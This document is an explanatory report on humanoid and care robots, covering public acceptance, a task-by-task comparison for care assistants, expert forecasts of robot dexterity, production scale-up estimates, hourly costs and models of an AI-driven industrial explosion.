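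A very close resemblance could even be a disadvantage. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human and begin to seem eerie. He called this drop in liking the uncanny valley. A general preference for humanlike looks is consistent with his idea, because respondents may have pictured a friendly robot that was obviously a machine. Designers can avoid the valley by aiming for that look, and they can put a friendly face on a wheeled robot as easily as on a legged one.

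Some people want a human being, and no improvement in a robot's appearance would satisfy them. Londoño and colleagues discuss the ethicist van Wynsberghe, who argues that care is a relationship with responsibilities and cannot be reduced to a set of tasks. On this view, a robot that copied every movement of a good nurse would still leave out part of care. Attitudes differ between cultures, however. The review *Nursing Staff’s Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* describes a study in which Finnish staff were more afraid than Japanese staff that robots would make care inhuman and increase loneliness, while Japanese staff were more likely to think that robots could relieve loneliness.

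People may also prefer a robot to a human carer. Wangmo and colleagues cite an experiment in which paid online workers chose care robots more often than human caregivers. Participants in poorer health, who are closer to needing care, were among those more likely to choose a human. Choices about imaginary robots may also change when people actually face a long wait for help, or no help, as the alternative.

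These results may not apply to other services. A hotel guest who checks in with a robot gives up far less privacy than a care home resident who needs help washing, so guests could be more willing to accept one. But a guest can go to another hotel, and a personal welcome may be part of what they are paying for. In a school, a robot might explain fractions well while parents still expect an adult to be responsible for the class.

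### A care assistant's job, task by task

A care home assistant's work shows how these arguments combine. The table compares a digital AI with two imaginary robots that are equally strong and equally skilled with their hands, one with a wheeled base and two arms and the other with a fully human shape. Most of the tasks come from the standard lists of daily activities that Tavares de Carvalho and colleagues used. The entries are judgments about what each machine could do, not test results.

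| Task | Main requirements | Digital AI | Wheeled robot with arms | Humanlike robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind residents about medicine and appointments | Digital | All | All | All |
| Watch for falls and record vital signs | Digital, with sensors | Most | All | All |
| Deliver meals and linen | Mobility, simple grip | None | All, on level floors | All, including stairs |
| Clean rooms and do laundry | Mobility, hands | Planning only | All, on level floors | All, including stairs |
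| Prepare food and help residents eat | Hands, touch | Planning only | All, if the resident agrees | All, if the resident agrees |
| Wash and dress residents and help them use the toilet | Hands, touch, trust | None | All, if the resident agrees | All, if the resident agrees |
| Move a resident from bed to chair | Strength, stability | None | All | All, but with a greater risk of falling |
| Walk with a resident | Mobility, steady support | None | Level routes | Level routes and stairs |
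| Comfort a frightened resident | Presence | Conversation | Conversation and simple touch | Perhaps more, but not for those who want a person |
| Decide on urgent care and answer for mistakes | Accountability | Advice | Advice | Advice |

The digital AI covers most of the first two tasks and can advise on the last. The wheeled robot adds nearly all the physical work. A human shape adds the ability to climb stairs and perhaps some comfort. Stairs would hardly matter in a care home with elevators, but in a two-story private house the robot might need to climb them every day. The wheeled robot might be better for moving a resident from bed to chair, because a heavy, low base is hard to tip over. A care home could also install a ceiling hoist and need no robot for the lifting.

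Staff and residents may disagree about which tasks to hand over. In one study in the review of nursing staff, nursing assistants wanted robots to help with daily activities, while therapists and registered nurses wanted help with medication, safety and mobility. Daily activities include washing and dressing, which people receiving care tend to be most reluctant to have robots do. A care home might therefore begin with laundry and deliveries, which few people mind giving to a machine. Staff would then have more time for residents, unless the owner chose to employ fewer staff.

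The last task stays with a person because someone has to answer to the family and the authorities if a robot ignores signs of a stroke. Lawmakers could make the operator or the manufacturer responsible, but the robot's shape would not affect that responsibility.

### What future humanoids might look like

In September 2025 Brooks predicted plenty of "humanoid" robots within 15 years, but said they would look like neither people nor today's humanoids. He expects them to have wheels instead of feet, at first two and later perhaps more. They will have one, two or three arms, some with five-fingered hands but many with two-fingered grippers or suction cups. They may see by projecting their own light or using wavelengths invisible to people. Some will have cameras in their hands, or low on the body to watch the ground. He thinks people will still call them all humanoids, just as "flying car" now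 often means an electric aircraft that never drives on a road.

There are already signs of this. Zheng and colleagues describe the robot in their main experiments as a "wheeled humanoid", and it has cameras on the inside of its wrists. Rethink Robotics, which Brooks founded earlier, sold thousands of factory robots that he counts as humanoids, although none had legs. Brooks has a commercial interest in the prediction, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

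A prediction that lets the meaning of "humanoid" change is hard to prove wrong. It would clearly fail if most robots sold as humanoids in 2040 walked on two legs and worked with five-fingered hands. For that to happen, legs would probably have to become cheap and safe enough that buyers no longer save much by choosing wheels.

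## Forecasts of when and how fast robots could catch up

Brooks's prediction about wheels concerns what robots will look like in 2040. Predictions of when robots will match people are further apart, partly because forecasters have different events in mind. Huang's forecasts in the table come from Nellis (2025), in *Nvidia CEO*, and from TechSpot (2026). Goldberg's comes from his interview with The Robot Report. Brooks made one forecast in his essay on touch and the other in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. The last two come from a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

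| Forecaster | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang (March 2025) | Humanoids are "wandering around" | In a few years, fewer than five |
| Jensen Huang (January 2026) | Humanoids match human-level ability | 2026 |
| Rodney Brooks (September 2025) | First profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity | More than ten years away |
| Rodney Brooks (2025) | Robots in use are no longer "pathetic compared to human hands" | After 2036 |
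| Ken Goldberg (August 2025) | Humanoids work as surgeons or butlers | Not within ten years |
| Ajeya Cotra | AI systems and their machines maintain and multiply themselves without people | More likely than not within ten years |
| Timothy B. Lee | The same | Median of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 |

Huang's two forecasts describe very different achievements. Humanoids with good legs and poor hands could wander around a factory, and he expected factories to adopt them first because the tasks there are well defined. His 2026 forecast is about matching people, and no humanoid is close to that standard even though the deadline is near.

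Brooks derives his ten years from the rule that a technology rarely reaches working robots within a decade of its first laboratory demonstration. In September 2025 he thought no laboratory had come close to demonstrating real dexterity, so the decade had not begun. If Physical Intelligence's household challenges three months later count as a demonstration, the same rule implies late 2035 at the earliest. His forecast is also loosely worded. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids insert connectors as fast as people do, and if that work is profitable, someone could argue that the forecast has already failed.

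In mid-2026 Brooks reviewed some older forecasts in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He still expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and by 2040 "(I hope!)". He expects a robot that can get around almost any US home no earlier than 2030 as an expensive product and no earlier than 2035 as an affordable one. He now thinks both of these dates are in danger because nobody has demonstrated this in a real, cluttered home. Figure's September 2026 test in 30 unfamiliar homes is some evidence of progress, though the company ran it itself. A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if robots arrive before the date, so it gives little idea of when they will arrive.

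Broader samples of expert opinion are scarce. Nautilus describes a debate at a conference in China where thousands of robotics engineers voted on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. The vast majority voted no, and even more did after hearing the arguments. But an engineer who expects very capable robots by 2040 could also vote no, because replacing most workers would take billions of machines. In April 2026, Epoch AI and the forecasting platform Metaculus released a series of questions about the future of robotics (Denain and Rivière, 2026, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*). Such questions have fixed wording and dates, so their answers are easier to check.

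All the dated forecasts in the table predate the September 2026 tests in which Astra controlled robot arms directly. Those tests should make early dates somewhat more plausible for slow work with a gripper, but they provide much less support for early dates for work with hands. The 53.9-day doubling time that Leet and colleagues estimated applies to a score on six short tasks.

### Better control or better bodies

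Cotra thinks humanoids are not very useful today mainly because the AI that controls them is not good enough. Companies already make more than 10,000 humanoids a year, so bodies would be available as soon as much better AI was developed. Lee agrees that the AI might be ready within ten years, but he doubts the bodies will be. Besides their hands, he worries about their durability. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor would not be worth buying.

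Lee is cautious partly because of an earlier forecast of his own. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes, brought people lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough. Lee suspects that repairs, human labor and low profit margins slowed their spread. Once a humanoid prototype has all the necessary human abilities, he expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

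Brooks expects an even longer wait. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, he writes that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely and that hardware takes longer. He adds that technologies that reshaped the world economy needed more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so. He says a method that finally works in the laboratory often improves every six months or so for a while, and people mistake that pace for the speed at which it will reach customers. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about all his earlier examples.

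*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that adoption could be faster this time. Generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Employing such a system would be more like hiring a skilled worker than installing a new machine, since it could work out for itself how to fit into the business. This is a good reason to expect faster adoption of digital workers, but a weaker one for robots, because Starship's customers did not have to reorganize much either.

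### How fast factories could make robots

Denain and Rivière estimated how production might grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They assume that human managers and workers run the expansion, without help from the new robots.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Possible annual production by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
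| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million a central estimate |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, judging only by past surges in demand |

The trend for humanoids is the least reliable. If it continued, companies would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but if production doubled only once a year, they would make about 1 million. Most buyers today want them for research or marketing, so current sales are a poor guide to demand from employers.

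Denain and Rivière used wartime production to estimate how a sudden rise in demand would affect robot production. US fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. For Soviet tanks, yearly growth rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. In the most comparable cases, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Production of four-legged robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a similar surge would raise this to 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold, or a doubling every five to seven months. For humanoids, the method gives production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

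Their final estimate for humanoids is lower because new factories take time. A new plant takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a US car plant can take as little as 6 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. This estimate assumes Agility's factory reaches 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière put its current output at 150 to 500, and even that is hard to reconcile with Agility's $1.8 million in sales in 2025. The estimate has better support from car factories, which make about as many vehicles per square foot as it assumes for humanoids.

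The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one at the joint. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. Cycloidal reducers, another type, would limit production to the same number. Suppliers' current plans would raise production about fourfold by 2030, and a surge in demand might raise it by 10 to 30 times. Cameras and batteries are plentiful enough that they would hardly limit production.

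Better hands could make this shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motors and similar devices) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. If each robot needed three times as many reducers of every type, the present limit would fall to about 170,000 robots a year. Finger joints also need much smaller reducers, which existing suppliers may not be able to make in large numbers.

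Even if factories made 10 million humanoids a year, the workforce would change slowly at first. If each robot did the work of one person, matching a billion workers would take a century at that rate, and several billion people do physical work. Whether the change takes decades or a few years depends on how long production keeps doubling.

### What an hour of robot work costs

Robot prices vary widely. Chinese manufacturers sell basic four-legged robots for about $1,600, according to Denain and Rivière. Binder lists Unitree's child-sized G1 at around $13,500 and gives a reported target of $20,000 for Optimus. Digit 5 costs about $200,000. Huang told journalists that renting a humanoid costs about $100,000, presumably for a year, which is close to what Agility charges for a Digit 5.

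The price alone says little about the cost of the work. The cost of doing what a person does in one hour is

c = (P / L + M) / (H × v)

where P is the price including deployment, L is the robot's life in years, M is upkeep per year, H is working hours per year, and v is its speed compared with a person's. For a Digit 5, P is $220,000 and M is $36,000. If it lasts five years and works 20 hours a day at a person's speed, c is about $11. The table compares it with Binder's hypothetical $30,000 robot, on the assumption that yearly upkeep is also 18% of the price. The five-year life is an assumption for both.

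| Conditions | Digit 5 | $30,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year life, 20 hours a day, a person's speed | $11 | $1.60 |
| The same, at half a person's speed | $22 | $3.10 |
| The same as the first row, but a one-year life | $35 | $4.80 |
| The same as the first row, but one eight-hour shift on weekdays | $38 | $5.50 |

Binder calculates that if his robot needed no upkeep and replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. The robot must last at least that long to be worth buying, which is why Lee's worn elbow matters so much.

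These figures leave out the cost of the AI. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, a frontier model, Astra, chose every movement, and its fees were $21 to $45 for each hour the robot worked. That is more than the cost of running a Digit 5 around the clock. Faster software and cheaper models should reduce these fees, and a small trained policy costs far less to run.

### AI-directed workers, then robots that build robots

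If robots could do all the work of making more robots, production might keep doubling without waiting for human workers. The research group Forethought sets out the best-known version of this idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it calls a rough note. Forethought expects AI to automate intellectual work first, because there is more data about it and a new system can run as millions of copies at once. It estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology every one to four years.

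In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI tells them how. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone, and an AI would watch, give specific advice and coordinate the work with that of others. Forethought multiplies three gains:

- AI makes the average worker about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Better planning makes firms about three times as productive, the present gap between top firms and the average.
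- The number of manual workers doubles as people leave intellectual jobs that AI now does.

Together these gains give a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. They probably overlap, since top firms' advantage comes partly from having better workers. Some of that advantage may also come from better machines, which firms can't get from advice, and twice as many workers would need more tools and buildings. Tenfold is therefore closer to an upper limit than a central estimate for today's factories, unless AI also finds methods that no firm yet uses.

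In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and Forethought estimates how long a population of robots and factories would take to double. One calculation starts from US manufacturing in 2022, which produced $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment. If all that production went into more buildings and equipment, the total would double in about two years. Forethought shortens this to a year or less because it expects AI management to make the equipment two to four times as productive.

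The other calculation starts from one humanoid. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive as the average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But a robot's price today covers only a small share of the cost of its factory, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. Rapid doubling would mean paying for new factories much sooner, so Forethought extends the time to one or two years. It then cuts this by up to half because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. Both calculations give a doubling time of about one year, although the note's appendix also gives "a few years" as its overall estimate.

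Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. From the cost history of other industries, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the first doubling takes T years and the rate doubles after every k doublings, the total time for an unlimited series of doublings is

kT + kT/2 + kT/4 + … = 2kT

If T is one year and k is three, all the growth would fit into six years; if k is five, it would take ten. Physical limits would stop the series long before it ended. Forethought uses fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, as a guide to how fast machines might eventually multiply. A third stage, with microscopic machines, depends on technology that nobody has built yet.

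Binder reaches a similar starting speed by another method. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and replaces human workers with robots and computer chips. He then calculates the fastest such an economy could grow if it reinvested its output. It would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. The present economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and extra factories would have nobody to staff them. If the automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

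The transition from today's economy would be slower. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two, while robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years. Robot production grows somewhat faster than in Denain and Rivière's estimate for humanoids, but Binder counts robots of every shape and assumes they can help build the factories.

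### Where the models assume dexterity

None of these studies predicts when robots will become dexterous. Denain and Rivière assume a sudden leap in ability. Forethought's calculation starts once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, and its second version assumes humanoids that can already do every physical task.

Binder argues for the assumption. An AI that could do every remote job would need real-time control and an understanding of space and physics, so he expects it to be able to operate a robot too. People already steer robots from a distance, so operating one is itself a remote job, and an AI that couldn't do it would not meet his definition. The argument is therefore sound, but it does not help predict when such an AI will arrive. Astra's weakness at turning objects in a robot hand suggests that AI may master most office work years before it can do every remote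 job.

Even an AI with excellent control would need to know what machines to build. Binder thinks this would be relatively straightforward. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a hook made of two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A machine can also have a tool mounted on its arm instead of gripping it. New factories could use parts that slide into place and equipment that a robot can replace as a whole module.

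This argument is convincing for new factories, where designers can remove much of the need for hands. It is less convincing for repairs in old buildings, where a worker may have to find a connector behind a panel by feel, or for threading a flexible cable through a crowded machine. Current AI models are also poor at machine design, judging by the unstable robot bases they designed in *RLE-Bench*. An AI that qualifies as AGI should do much better, but it would still have to build and test its designs.

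Lee raises the related problem of tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down. He thinks it could take decades to restart the factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this work by then, because automating it is profitable, and that a more general AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

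### If hands arrive late

Binder argues that a few tasks beyond the reach of robots would not prevent rapid growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could switch to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. The same reasoning gives much less room when more of the work needs people:

| Share of work that only people can do | Growth before labor runs short | Doublings |
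|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| 20% | 5-fold | 2.3 |
| 33% | 3-fold | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2-fold | 1 |

At one doubling a year, engineers would have more than four years to automate the remaining tasks if 5% of the work still needed human hands, and about a year and a half if a third did. A delay in robot dexterity would therefore be a small problem if it affected only a few unusual tasks, but a serious one if it affected ordinary assembly and repair.

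People who follow AI instructions could bridge part of this gap. They have hands and a sense of touch and can climb into cramped spaces, while the AI could supply the knowledge that normally takes years of training. Someone with a camera and an earpiece might replace a pump they had never seen, because the AI would identify the fault and point out each bolt. If this doubled what each worker could do, as Forethought assumes, the table's limit on growth would rise from threefold to sixfold. Lee thinks AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

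The method would work better for some jobs than for others. A novice can learn through an earpiece which wire to cut, but plastering and surgery require manual skill that takes practice. Workers also have to be in the right place. Lee points out that a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile for the 1% of the job that its machines cannot do. He estimates that AI would need tens of millions of people for such tasks, while Cotra thinks it is plausible that thousands would be enough. People might also refuse to work under constant supervision, as Lee hopes they would.

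Recordings of this work could also help close the gap. Millions of workers with cameras would produce far more of the kind of video that helped robot hands in the *EgoScale* experiments. The video would include repairs and other unusual jobs, but it still wouldn't record touch.

### From human-level to superhuman robots

Once a robot had human-level skill, some advantages would follow with little extra research. A company could copy the skill to every other robot of the same design, while each person has to learn a trade from the beginning. The robots could work at night and wouldn't get bored. Forethought calculates a sixfold advantage for robots, with a factor of three from longer hours and only a factor of two from better work. Industrial arms have also exceeded human arms in force and precision for more than half a century, according to Binder.

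Working longer hours would raise a robot's weekly output but wouldn't make it better at its tasks. Strength and precision are also hard to combine with a general skill. An industrial arm is precise when it repeats a programmed movement in a fixed place, but Xu and colleagues found that a learned skill needs far more training data as tolerances shrink.

Robots would probably take longest to become fast at delicate work. To handle objects faster than a skilled person, a robot has to react within a fraction of a second when something slips, which requires better hands, touch sensors and control. It would also have to learn much of this through practice instead of from human demonstrations. Lee compares the problem to flight. Aircraft surpass birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can also land on a branch. Robots could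 similarly outdo people at lifting, assembly and long-distance transport while remaining worse at work inside a crowded cabinet.

When The Robot Report asked Goldberg about claims by Elon Musk and others that robots will outperform human surgeons within five years, he said robots are advancing quickly, "but not that quickly". Strength and endurance are easy advantages for robots, but they would add little in surgery. A surgical robot would need to feel how firmly it is pulling on tissue and respond at once to unexpected bleeding, and hospitals would want evidence from a very large number of operations before letting it work alone.
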